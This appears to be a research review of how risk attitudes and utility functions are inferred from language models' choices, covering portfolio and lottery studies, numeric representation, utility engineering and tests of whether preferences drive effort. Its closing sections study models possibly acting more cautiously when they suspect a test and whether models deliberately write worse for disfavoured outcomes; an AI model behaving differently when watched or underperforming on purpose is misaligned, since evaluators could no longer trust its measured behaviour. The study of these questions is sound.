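All twelve models got perfect scores on two of the tests that the table leaves out. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher mean and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts, and their logits crossed the point of indifference when one portfolio changed gradually into another. Circular preferences were rare except in Claude 4.5 Haiku, where they appeared in about one in seven of the cases that could be scored. In the remaining test, most models put nearly all their probability on valid answers, but Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter elsewhere.

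The models did much worse when an irrelevant detail changed. When both labels described the same portfolio, several models almost always picked the same label. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no harm because the portfolios are identical, but their appendix shows that position also affects choices between different portfolios. Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was better in every respect, 14% of the comparisons that traded return against risk, and 42% of the comparisons that the fitted formula rated as equal.

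Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to those odds changing by a factor of about 15. However, the score also depends on how large a model's logits are. One extra percentage point of expected return raises the logit by about 1.48 in Gemma 4 but by only 0.039 in Llama 3.1 (8B). Dividing the change in log odds by these figures roughly converts it to percentage points of return. The result is about 1.8 points for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama, although Llama has the highest score in the table. This report introduces the conversion, which treats each average score as if it came from a single comparison.

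The wording of the prompt can affect measured risk aversion as much as the choice of model. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open-weight models with two other prompts that contained the same numbers. In a terse layout, b fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 for Llama 3.1 (8B), too close to zero to count as risk aversion, and from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral 3. Gemma 4's estimates stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings. A single value of b may therefore describe how Gemma 4 handles these portfolios reasonably well, but it would be misleading for Llama.

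Asking four of the models to explain their reasoning first had no consistent effect on their caution. The estimate of b fell for Llama 3.1 (8B) and Ministral 3 and rose for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 (8B). The effect of position became stronger in all four.

### Training a chosen risk attitude into a model

If b measures something real about a model, researchers should be able to set it to a chosen value and then recover that value. Buchanan and Foster tried this with Llama 3.1 (8B) by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change its parameters. For each training question, they calculated the logit gap that a chosen b implies and trained the model to produce it. With targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they measured b as 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new questions. Both targets lie outside the 95% intervals implied by the published standard errors, although Buchanan and Foster state that they lie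 inside. The differences are too small to matter in practice.

The fine-tuned models were also more consistent. Their scores for treating identical portfolios alike rose above 0.98, and those with a worse third option were 0.95 and 0.80. The training had directly penalised these inconsistencies. An earlier version without most of those penalties matched the lower target for b almost perfectly but scored only 0.61 and 0.36 on the same two tests. So a model can fit the utility formula closely on pairs of portfolios and still respond strongly to irrelevant features of the question.

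Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, reached a similar result with lotteries. One question, for example, offered a choice between a lottery that pays $100 or $200 with equal probability and one that pays $120 with 60% probability and $140 otherwise. They trained six small models to choose according to utility functions that ranged from strongly risk averse to risk seeking. With the more successful of two training methods, the models' choices matched those generated by the target function on 85% to 98% of new questions. Showing the models up to 40 examples in the prompt had no such effect.

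Wang and colleagues also fitted many types of utility function to the models' original choices. The best one predicted 94% of choices by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been trained to follow instructions, but only 60% for a reasoning model based on Llama, where guessing would get about half right. They warn against interpreting a utility curve before checking how well it predicts choices. Many of the best-fitting functions were not concave, unlike those fitted by Buchanan and Foster, whose quadratic formula allows only one kind of curvature and so could not have revealed a more complicated shape.

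### Lotteries and newer models

Lottery studies suggest that models trained to reason are closer to risk neutral than conversational models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of lotteries. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected money. The leading conversational models' choices correlated below 0.5 with that agent's and depended more on the order of the options and on whether the prompt described gains or losses. Comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a main cause of the difference.

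Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past outcomes. This greatly changed the conversational models' choices but had only a modest effect on the leading reasoning models. A list of 20 outcomes may not match the true odds, so even an agent that reads it perfectly could have reason to change its choice. The lists may therefore differ from the clouds of coins shown to people, which are a noisier display of the same lottery.

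The fitted risk parameters in this study are much less certain than the choices. Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory in two ways. For the human participants, the two versions fitted about equally well, but one gave a value function of x^0.04, which is extremely concave, and the other gave x^0.87, which is nearly linear. The first version included one parameter for loss aversion and another for the consistency of choices. The data could not separate these two parameters when all the outcomes were losses, and the curvature shifted to compensate.

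In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured how the risk attitudes of OpenAI models have changed over time. The models chose between an even chance of 20 units of an invented currency and a sure amount between 5 and 15 units. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure means risk neutrality, although the gamble's expected value is 10, because the sure amounts were whole numbers. A model that gambles when offered 9 and takes the sure amount when offered 10 has its switching point at 9.5.

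Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly choose by calculating expected value. Older models were closer to risk neutral when they could see all the sure amounts at once or could reason before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. Noisy processing would explain this, since an exact calculation replaces a rough judgment. But asking a model to reason might also lead it to follow the textbook rule of maximising expected value, even if it would otherwise have chosen differently.

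The trend has exceptions. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 units depending on whether the sure amounts were shown together or separately, while those of three other current models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, did not change.

Even stable models can change their risk attitudes when the stakes change. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles that were equally likely to pay half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's required premium rose from 1.00 to about 1.09, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 1.11 to 1.32. Noise on a logarithmic scale, with the same prior at all stakes, would produce a constant premium. People in Holt and Laury's experiment hardly changed their choices when hypothetical stakes rose, so these models do not simply reproduce that behavior, though they might have learned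 from text that large sums call for caution.

Five of nine models also chose differently depending on who would receive the payoff. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 9.10 and 7.98. Imprecise encoding of the amounts cannot easily explain this, because the prompts gave the same amounts in both cases. The models may be estimating what a person would want, or following a norm of caution with other people's money.

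A model's measured risk attitude can depend heavily on the task. Qwen3-8B was risk averse in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment but close to risk neutral in the gambles over money and invented currency. The amount of reasoning may have contributed to the difference, since Buchanan and Foster required an immediate answer while Mikaelson and colleagues left reasoning at the developer's default setting.

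Other studies also have mixed results. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), choices largely followed expected value, but prospect theory fitted best for eight of nine models. Their loss aversion was weak, as losses counted 0.88 to 1.59 times as much as gains, compared with about 2 times in people. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that models' risk attitudes cluster in a narrow part of the human range. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a betting task with known odds and found that fitted risk aversion was higher than in people for some models and lower for others.

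### How language models represent numbers

The noisy-perception account of human caution starts from evidence that people represent numbers approximately on a logarithmic scale. Language models seem to represent numbers in a similar way. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, gave two models sentences containing numbers from 1 to 1,000 and recorded the internal vectors the models computed for each number. In the later half of both models, the distances between vectors matched the differences between the numbers' logarithms better than they matched the differences between the numbers themselves. In the Llama model's closest-matching layers, the correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithms and 0.51 to 0.69 for the numbers themselves. A third model showed the same pattern.

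Efficient coding could explain this, because small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web pages and found that the frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to n^(−0.77). But Cacioli did not test whether changing the training text would change the representation.

The models' logarithmic internal vectors are only weakly linked to their behaviour. Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger when they were written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75% of the time when the quantities differed by 5% and 89% of the time when one was three times the other. The accuracy of Mistral, the other main model, depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio. Both models performed at chance when they compared durations or distances,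 although their internal vectors for these were also logarithmic. The mixed units, such as minutes and hours, may have caused this failure.

Cacioli also altered the internal vectors along the direction that represents size. In an early layer of Llama, this changed the answers about four times as much as altering them in random directions did. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it changed the answers only 1.2 times as much. The model may therefore make little use of its most clearly logarithmic representation when it compares numbers, although altering a single direction could miss more complicated uses.

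Other researchers describe the representation differently. Cacioli reports that Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a linear code, Levy and Geva (2025) a separate circular code for each digit, and Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) a code built from waves. Cacioli argues that the linear finding is compatible with a logarithmic scale, because a smooth curve is almost straight over short stretches. Cacioli also compared how well logarithmic size and the number of digits explained the distances between vectors. Logarithmic size explained 55% to 63% of the variation, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. This does not fully answer Levy and Geva, because their finding concerns which digits a number contains rather than how many it has.

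The difference matters for risk attitudes because the formula for the required premium assumes a noisy sense of size, not misread digits. As with people, a logarithmic scale leads to apparent risk aversion only when combined with noise and shrinkage, or with averaging before decoding. An open-weight model computes the same logits each time it reads the same prompt, so it has no encoding noise that varies between repetitions. Any imprecision would have to appear as differences in its logits across prompts that mean the same thing.

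### Estimates that move towards the average

Language models show something like shrinkage when a quantity is hard to read. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to estimate the ratio of two line lengths, the position of a marker, the distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation. In some tasks, the models' estimates moved towards the middle of the range they had seen, as people's do. The evidence for this was stronger when the models saw pictures than when they received the same information as text.

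Ma and colleagues stress that any habit of moving answers towards a fixed number would produce the same pattern, so it does not prove that a model uses Bayes' rule. They therefore tested whether models relied more on earlier examples when the pictures were blurred, when the prompt gave the range of recent values, or when more examples were available. More accurate models generally adjusted in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but accurate models did not always use uncertain information well. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect on the path task in text, yet when it had both the text and the picture, it gave too much weight to the picture, which was less reliable.

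None of this involved payoffs printed as numbers. A model has to estimate the length of a line, but a lottery prompt gives the prize exactly. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of 7.57 implies a required premium of 10/7.57, or 1.32. For noisy perception to explain that premium under the logarithmic model from the earlier section, ν would have to be about 63% of σ. If σ were 0.5, the typical error in reading an amount would be more than 30%.

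Such large errors seem unlikely for printed numerals. In Cacioli's experiment, the much smaller Llama model identified the larger of two numerals 99.9% of the time. The perception account could still hold if language models can compare numerals exactly but use a rough sense of size when they evaluate a gamble, as Khaw and colleagues argue people do. There is no direct evidence of this in language models yet.

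### Could encoding explain the caution about portfolios?

The following analysis is original to this report. Suppose a language model chooses as if only expected return mattered, but reads μ with noise and shrinks its estimate towards a prior. If the noise is the same for both portfolios, the model picks the one with the higher signal, regardless of s. Two portfolios with a mean of 10% would be equally attractive on average, even if one had a standard deviation of 10 and the other 50. The same holds if the model reads μ on a logarithmic scale. Noise in reading μ therefore cannot explain why Buchanan and Foster's models require a higher return when s is larger. Noise in reading s cannot explain it either, because a risk-neutral model ignores s.

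Encoding could produce an apparent dislike of risk if the model treated a large s as a sign that the stated mean is unreliable. It would then act like the donor who discounts rough estimates of a charity's impact. For a prior with mean M and standard deviation σ, its estimate of the return would be

M + β(μ − M), where β = σ²/(σ² + s²).

In this version, s replaces the encoding noise ν. With σ = 10 percentage points, β is 0.5 when s is 10 and 0.1 when s is 30. The table shows the resulting estimates for two priors.

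| Stated mean | M = 8%, s = 10 | M = 8%, s = 30 | M = 0%, s = 10 | M = 0%, s = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 8% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 12% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

A larger s pulls the model's estimate of a return closer to the prior mean. With a prior mean of 8%, the model therefore looks risk averse when the stated mean is 12% and risk seeking when it is 4%. It would even rank a portfolio with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 30, which it estimates at 7.5%, above one with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 10.

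Buchanan and Foster's results count against this version, because all twelve models ranked a portfolio higher whenever it was better on both measures. The models could still be shrinking the returns only slightly, or towards a prior near or below the lowest return on offer. A model with a prior mean of 0% always favours the smaller s when the means are equal. It also estimates the 6% portfolio from the earlier example at 3.0% and the 12% portfolio at 1.2%, so it chooses the more cautious 6% portfolio.

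The logits that Buchanan and Foster collected could help test this remaining version. With a prior mean of 0%, raising s from 10 to 30 lowers the estimated return by 0.8 points when μ is 2% and by 7.2 points when μ is 18%. In their utility formula, the same increase in s lowers utility by 800b at every μ, which is 4 points if b is 0.005. Researchers could check whether the effect of s on the logits grows with μ.

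They could also offer portfolios with negative expected returns. A model that shrinks its estimates of expected return towards 0% would favour the larger s, whereas the quadratic formula with a positive b would still favour the smaller one. This test alone would not be conclusive, because prospect theory also predicts risk seeking over losses. It would also help to tell the model that the expected return is known exactly and that s describes only how much actual returns vary. This should remove the caution if it comes from uncertainty about μ, but not if it comes from an aversion to variable returns.

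No published study appears to have tested whether errors in encoding numbers explain risk attitudes in language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) comes closest, estimating models' preferences together with the errors they make in turning those preferences into choices. But it uses games and does not model errors in reading the numbers.

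## When a utility function inferred from an AI system can be trusted

A utility function inferred from an AI system can be trusted to the extent that it predicts choices that weren't used to infer it. The easiest test is to hold back some of the original questions and predict the system's answers. Harder tests are to predict its choices after changing the wording or the task, or to predict what it does while working on something else. A function that passes the easiest test can still fail these. Qwen3-8B, for example, was risk averse about portfolios but close to risk neutral about gambles over money.

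### Utility engineering and its critics

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next with mean m and variance v, so that

P(choose x over y) = Φ[(m_x − m_y) / √(v_x + v_y)].

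The more capable a language model was, the better this formula predicted its held-out choices. Circular preferences also became rarer, falling below 1% of the sampled cases for the largest models.

Mazeika and colleagues then added gambles over the same outcomes. More capable models came closer to valuing each gamble at its expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems and that developers should examine and change them directly.

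Some of the inferred values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues derived such exchange rates by fitting a curve, a·log N + b, to the utility of N lives in each country, then finding how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. If both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b.

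Noisy perception of N could distort this rate, a possibility Mazeika and colleagues do not consider. A model that shrinks its estimate of log N would have a fitted slope of βa, so a true exchange rate of R would appear as R^(1/β). With β = 0.7, a true rate of 5 would appear as 10. This shrinkage can exaggerate a bias between countries but cannot create one, because a rate of 1 stays at 1.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected that a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without describing values that extend to new ones. They took 100 of the same outcomes and produced six variants of each, three better and three worse. If a model prefers an outcome to some rival, it should choose an improved version over that rival at least as often. They compared all seven versions with 30 rivals and counted how often the model's preference never fell as the outcome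 improved. This held 59.5% of the time on average across 16 model configurations. Misunderstanding which version was better cannot explain most of the failures, because the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions directly.

This test is strict. Each comparison has six steps from the worst version to the best, so an independent 8% chance of a reversal at each step would lower the pass rate to about 60%. However, a model whose preferences don't change at all with the improvements also passes, because it has no reversals. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate (80.1%), but its preference rose clearly with the quality of the outcome in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest share of any configuration.

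The results still show that good prediction does not require coherent values. The base version of GLM-4.5, trained only to predict text, passed only 10.1% of the comparisons, but a simple regression on the quality of the outcome and the identity of the rival predicted its held-out choices well. Ajayi and colleagues also found that coherence did not rise steadily with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4. They caution that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges another assumption of utility engineering, that a model's choices come from a single ranking.

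### Preferences offered as incentives

A language model that values one outcome more than another might be expected to work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities for each model in four domains, using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. Three domains involved saving various numbers of lives, which differed by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth involved government policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. They also rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved.

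The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. In the prompt, Zhou and Ackerman promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text was selected as the best. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without knowing about the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 such comparisons.

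They also checked whether quality changed when they urged the model in the prompt to make its best effort, or called it "world-class" instead of "skilled". They also offered some outcomes that almost any model would have learned to treat as harmful.

| First text compared with second | Share of wins for the first text, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
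| High-ranked outcome, care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Urged to make an effort, not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class", "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Urging a model to make an effort clearly improved its work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but a preferred outcome did so in none. The judges called 54% of the comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes ties, so the difference across all the texts was smaller than 51.2% suggests. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably increase the difference, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays.

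Part of this result is compatible with expected utility. Saving one person is better than saving nobody, so an agent that doesn't mind effort should do its best whether one life is at stake or a thousand. But the models were not doing their best, since urging them to try harder improved their work. The policy domain is a stronger test because a model may rank the lowest policies, such as a nationwide ban on abortion, below no change at all. A motivated agent would then write badly on purpose. Zhou and Ackerman found no significant link between the utility gap and quality in that domain or any other.

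The consequences described in the prompt did have some effect on the models, which wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, perhaps because training had taught them to avoid helping with it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences found through forced choices are not desires that motivate a model's work, so a disturbing preference is not necessarily a safety concern. But they did not test the newest frontier models, and a preference could still matter when a model has to choose between outcomes directly.

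Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found this kind of influence. They measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 entities a user might donate to. When a simulated user asked which of two entities deserved a donation, the models' advice followed their own preferences almost perfectly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when they liked the entities less.

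The fitted preferences predicted the models' advice about donations much better than their effort on other tasks. Donation advice closely resembles the questions used to infer the preferences. To test effort, Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would earn money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed some evidence of the opposite, and two showed no clear relation. Even in the model with the strongest relation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. Longer tasks that required tools showed no effect, though the experiment was too small to detect a slight one.

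### Estimating values and mistakes together

A utility function may also fail to transfer because the researcher has mistaken errors for values. The Preference-Behavior Model of Abels and colleagues estimates both at once from games in which a language model and a partner repeatedly choose between 0 and 10 tokens. The values are the weights in the utility function

U = w_m[(1 − s)X + sY] − w_q|X − Y| + w_e·Z,

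where X is the model's own money, Y is its partner's money and Z is an environmental outcome. The share s measures altruism. It is 0 if the model cares only about its own money and 1 if it cares only about its partner's. A positive w_q means that the model dislikes inequality. The sizes of w_m, w_q and w_e must sum to 1, because otherwise the fit could not tell stronger values from more precise choices.

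Five further parameters describe how the model turns its values into actions. The first is the precision λ from the logit choice rule. A discount factor δ gives less weight to later rounds, and ω is the probability that the model looks only at the current round. The fourth parameter is a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action. The last is a lapse rate ε, the probability of choosing completely at random. The probability of an action is then

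(1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ω·P_one] + ε/11,

where P_full and P_one are the logit probabilities with and without planning ahead.

A simple case shows why both sets of parameters are necessary. Suppose each token the language model contributes to a shared pot returns 0.6 tokens to it and gives 0.7 to its partner, and the partner always copies the model's previous contribution. For each token it contributes, the model loses 0.4 tokens now and gains 0.7 in the next round. A selfish model that plans ahead should contribute if δ is above 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. A model that considers only the current round should contribute only if it is altruistic, with s above 0.4/1.1, or about 0.36 (ignoring inequality and the environment). An observer who assumed that the model never plans ahead would mistake a selfish model's planning for altruism. The last round helps to separate the two, because the partner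 can no longer reciprocate.

To estimate the parameters, Abels and colleagues calculate how likely the observed choices would be under each combination of values and mistakes. They then apply Bayes' rule, with priors that favour good planning and few errors, to get a range of plausible combinations instead of a single best one. If selfishness and short-sightedness explain a set of choices equally well, the estimate of altruism remains uncertain.

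They applied this method to Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 in three games. In the first, contributions benefit both players but cost the contributor money. In the second, the players may suffer a loss if they contribute too little between them. In the third, they share a resource that they can exhaust. The models also took 15 tests that measured the same values through one-off decisions. Most of these tests were adapted from experiments with people.

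In the tests, all three language models valued their partner's money about as much as their own. In the games, the same models' estimated altruism was close to zero, and they usually put less weight on the environment than in the tests. Poor planning cannot explain the whole difference, because the models earned more for themselves in the last round than the tests predicted.

Abels and colleagues instructed the models to adopt various priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and compared the resulting estimates across settings. Estimates of the material and environmental weights from one game generally matched those from another game better than the test results did. This advantage was smaller for inequality, and there was little difference for altruism.

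Abels and colleagues also used all the parameters from one game to predict choices in another without refitting. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner with the priorities in the instructions. They also gave higher probabilities to the models' actual choices, but this is less impressive because the perfect planner assigns almost no probability to mistakes. The researchers did not compare these predictions with predictions from the tests in the same way. Their evidence that games transfer better comes from the match between estimates and from the failed predictions in the last round.

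Estimates from the games may have transferred better because the games make several goals compete in a single decision, while many of the tests isolate one trade-off. The estimates from a game also include the model's typical mistakes. Another possible explanation is that games with an immediate cost and a shared danger resemble each other. Estimates from the game with the threat of a loss, which has features of both the others, gave the best predictions. Abels and colleagues used one description of each game, so the transfer might depend partly on wording. They acknowledge that estimating values and mistakes jointly may not separate them uniquely, and their model leaves out errors in reading the numbers.

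### When the assumed mistakes are wrong

Any method that infers utility from choices needs a theory of how the agent errs. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from a sequence of actions, have studied how much a wrong theory distorts the inferred rewards. One common theory is that the agent always acts optimally. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, applies the logit choice rule to the long-run value of each action.

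*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the optimality assumption tolerates no misspecification, while Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterises exactly which kinds, including a wrong value of λ. An observer who assumes the wrong λ infers rewards on the wrong scale but still ranks courses of action correctly.

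None of the standard theories is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 waits one period for an outcome worth 10 instead of taking one worth 8 now. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.7 must conclude that the later outcome is worth more than 8/0.7, or about 11.4. If the observer then had to choose for the agent between that outcome and one worth 11, with both available immediately, the observer would choose the one worth 10, and the agent would be worse off. Abels and colleagues reduce this danger by estimating the discount factor and telling the language model exactly how its partner will behave. Outside an experiment, a researcher may not know what an AI system expects its actions to do.

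Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even a very mild error in the theory of how preferences produce choices can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. Their result does not show that such large errors are typical. Rabin's argument suggests how they can arise with gambles, since an observer who mistakes the effects of noisy perception for a concave utility function over wealth can end up predicting absurd refusals of large bets.

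Shrinkage, unlike response noise, moves the 50% point, so the tolerance for a wrong λ does not help here. An observer who treats encoding noise as response noise will infer a utility function with the wrong curvature, however carefully they estimate λ.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring the agent's beliefs separately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for both its probability for each possibility and its decision, then find the utilities that best explain its decisions. For example, a model that is indifferent about treating a patient with a stated 10% chance of disease appears to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. This inference works only if the model acts on the probability it states. If it acts as though the chance were 20%, the correct ratio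 is four.

### Six conditions

A researcher who only wants to predict how a language model will answer the same kind of question can test the utility function on fresh questions. Using the function in other settings, or reading it as a description of what the model values, requires more evidence. The six conditions below address the main ways the function could fail. Researchers have tested some of these conditions thoroughly and others hardly at all.

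The first condition is that choices do not depend on the order of the options, their labels or the presence of an irrelevant alternative. Failures are easy to detect because the model changes its answer when nothing of value has changed. Many models fail to some degree, as Buchanan and Foster found with portfolios. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options. Changing the labels mostly did not affect their choices, but changing the order had more effect, especially at middle time horizons for most model families and at 20 to 50 years for Claude models.

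Averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can hide inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option gets the same average as one that is indifferent, but the two behave differently when the options appear in a fixed order. Researchers therefore need to report the answers for each order separately.

Other details of a question can affect choices as much. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models chose a premium product 248% more often for a special treat than for a normal purchase, and 36% more often when they paid with a gift card instead of a checking account. A special occasion may be a good reason to spend more, but the source of the money is a weaker one, so the second result is closer to inconsistency.

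A trustworthy utility function should also stay the same when the numbers appear in another format or the model has more time to reason. If a model is cautious about "a 50% chance of $20" but not about "one chance in two of twenty dollars", its utility for money cannot explain the difference. Ge and colleagues' lists of past outcomes came close to testing this, but rewriting the same amounts and probabilities as words, fractions or sums would be a cleaner test.

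The evidence on reasoning is better but mixed. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning raised the pass rates of GPT-5.4 Nano from 25.3% to 58.2% and the full GPT-5.4 from 41.3% to 58.6%, but lowered that of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. Since reasoning can also change measured risk aversion in either direction, an estimate from a model's immediate answers should not be used to predict its choices when it reasons, or vice versa, without a new test.

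The third condition concerns the other payoffs in the context. A model, like a person, may judge a prize differently after a series of large prizes than after a series of small ones. Ma and colleagues found that models' estimates of lengths and durations can drift towards the middle of the range they have seen, but no one has yet run the equivalent experiment with gambles. It would present the same test gambles after different sets of earlier gambles, within a single conversation.

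If noise in reading the amounts caused all of GPT-4.1's required premium of 1.32, ν²/σ² would be about 0.4. If a wider range of earlier payoffs in this experiment then doubled σ and left ν unchanged, the premium would fall to 2^0.1, or about 1.07. If ν grew in proportion to σ, the premium would not change. It would also not change under a fixed utility function, so a stable premium would not distinguish noisy perception from a fixed utility function. A large shift would show that the fitted function depends on the context, though a reference point that moves with recent payoffs could also cause such a shift.

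Fourth, the risk premium should persist when the noise falls. If it disappears, the curvature of the inferred utility function reflected imprecise processing, and a researcher who used that function to choose on the model's behalf would preserve an error. Choices at several noise levels can in principle separate imprecise processing from risk aversion, provided that the prior stays fixed. Researchers have begun to run such tests with people, but not yet with language models.

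A calculator or a written calculation might reduce the noise in a language model, but either could also lead the model to follow the textbook rule of maximizing expected value instead of a real preference for safety. To check, a researcher could have the model calculate the expected values and then tell it that it need not choose the option with the higher one. A model with a stable preference for safety should still require a risk premium. Any remaining caution would not prove concave utility, since a model that averages before decoding would also stay cautious.

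The fifth condition is that the inferred utility function also predicts behavior in tasks with consequences. The evidence includes clear failures, above all the essays and translations that did not improve when a preferred outcome was at stake, and a clear success in the advice about donations. Neither experiment measured an attitude to risk. A direct test would first estimate a model's required premium from gambles, then give it a job with a safe method and a risky one, such as buying supplies at a fixed price or bidding for them at auction. The premium should predict how much cheaper the auction has to be, on average, before the model chooses it.

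The last condition is that the model chooses the same way when it does not suspect a test. A model might be cautious in an evaluation because it expects the evaluators to approve of caution, and then take more risks in ordinary use. Repeating the evaluation would not reveal this, because the model would be cautious each time. Slama and colleagues say that their models may have recognised the prompts as research and that the effect on their results is unclear. Zhou and Ackerman's prompts could not test this condition, because most of them told the model it was taking part in a blind evaluation.

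A better test would place equivalent choices in ordinary work tasks and compare them with the model's answers to explicit questions about gambles. Researchers could also check whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test, but a model could detect a test without mentioning it. Realistic tasks are also harder to interpret because they contain more details that could legitimately affect a choice. If a model is more cautious with a company's budget than with an invented currency, it may have detected that the invented currency was part of a test, or it may be more careful with other people's money.
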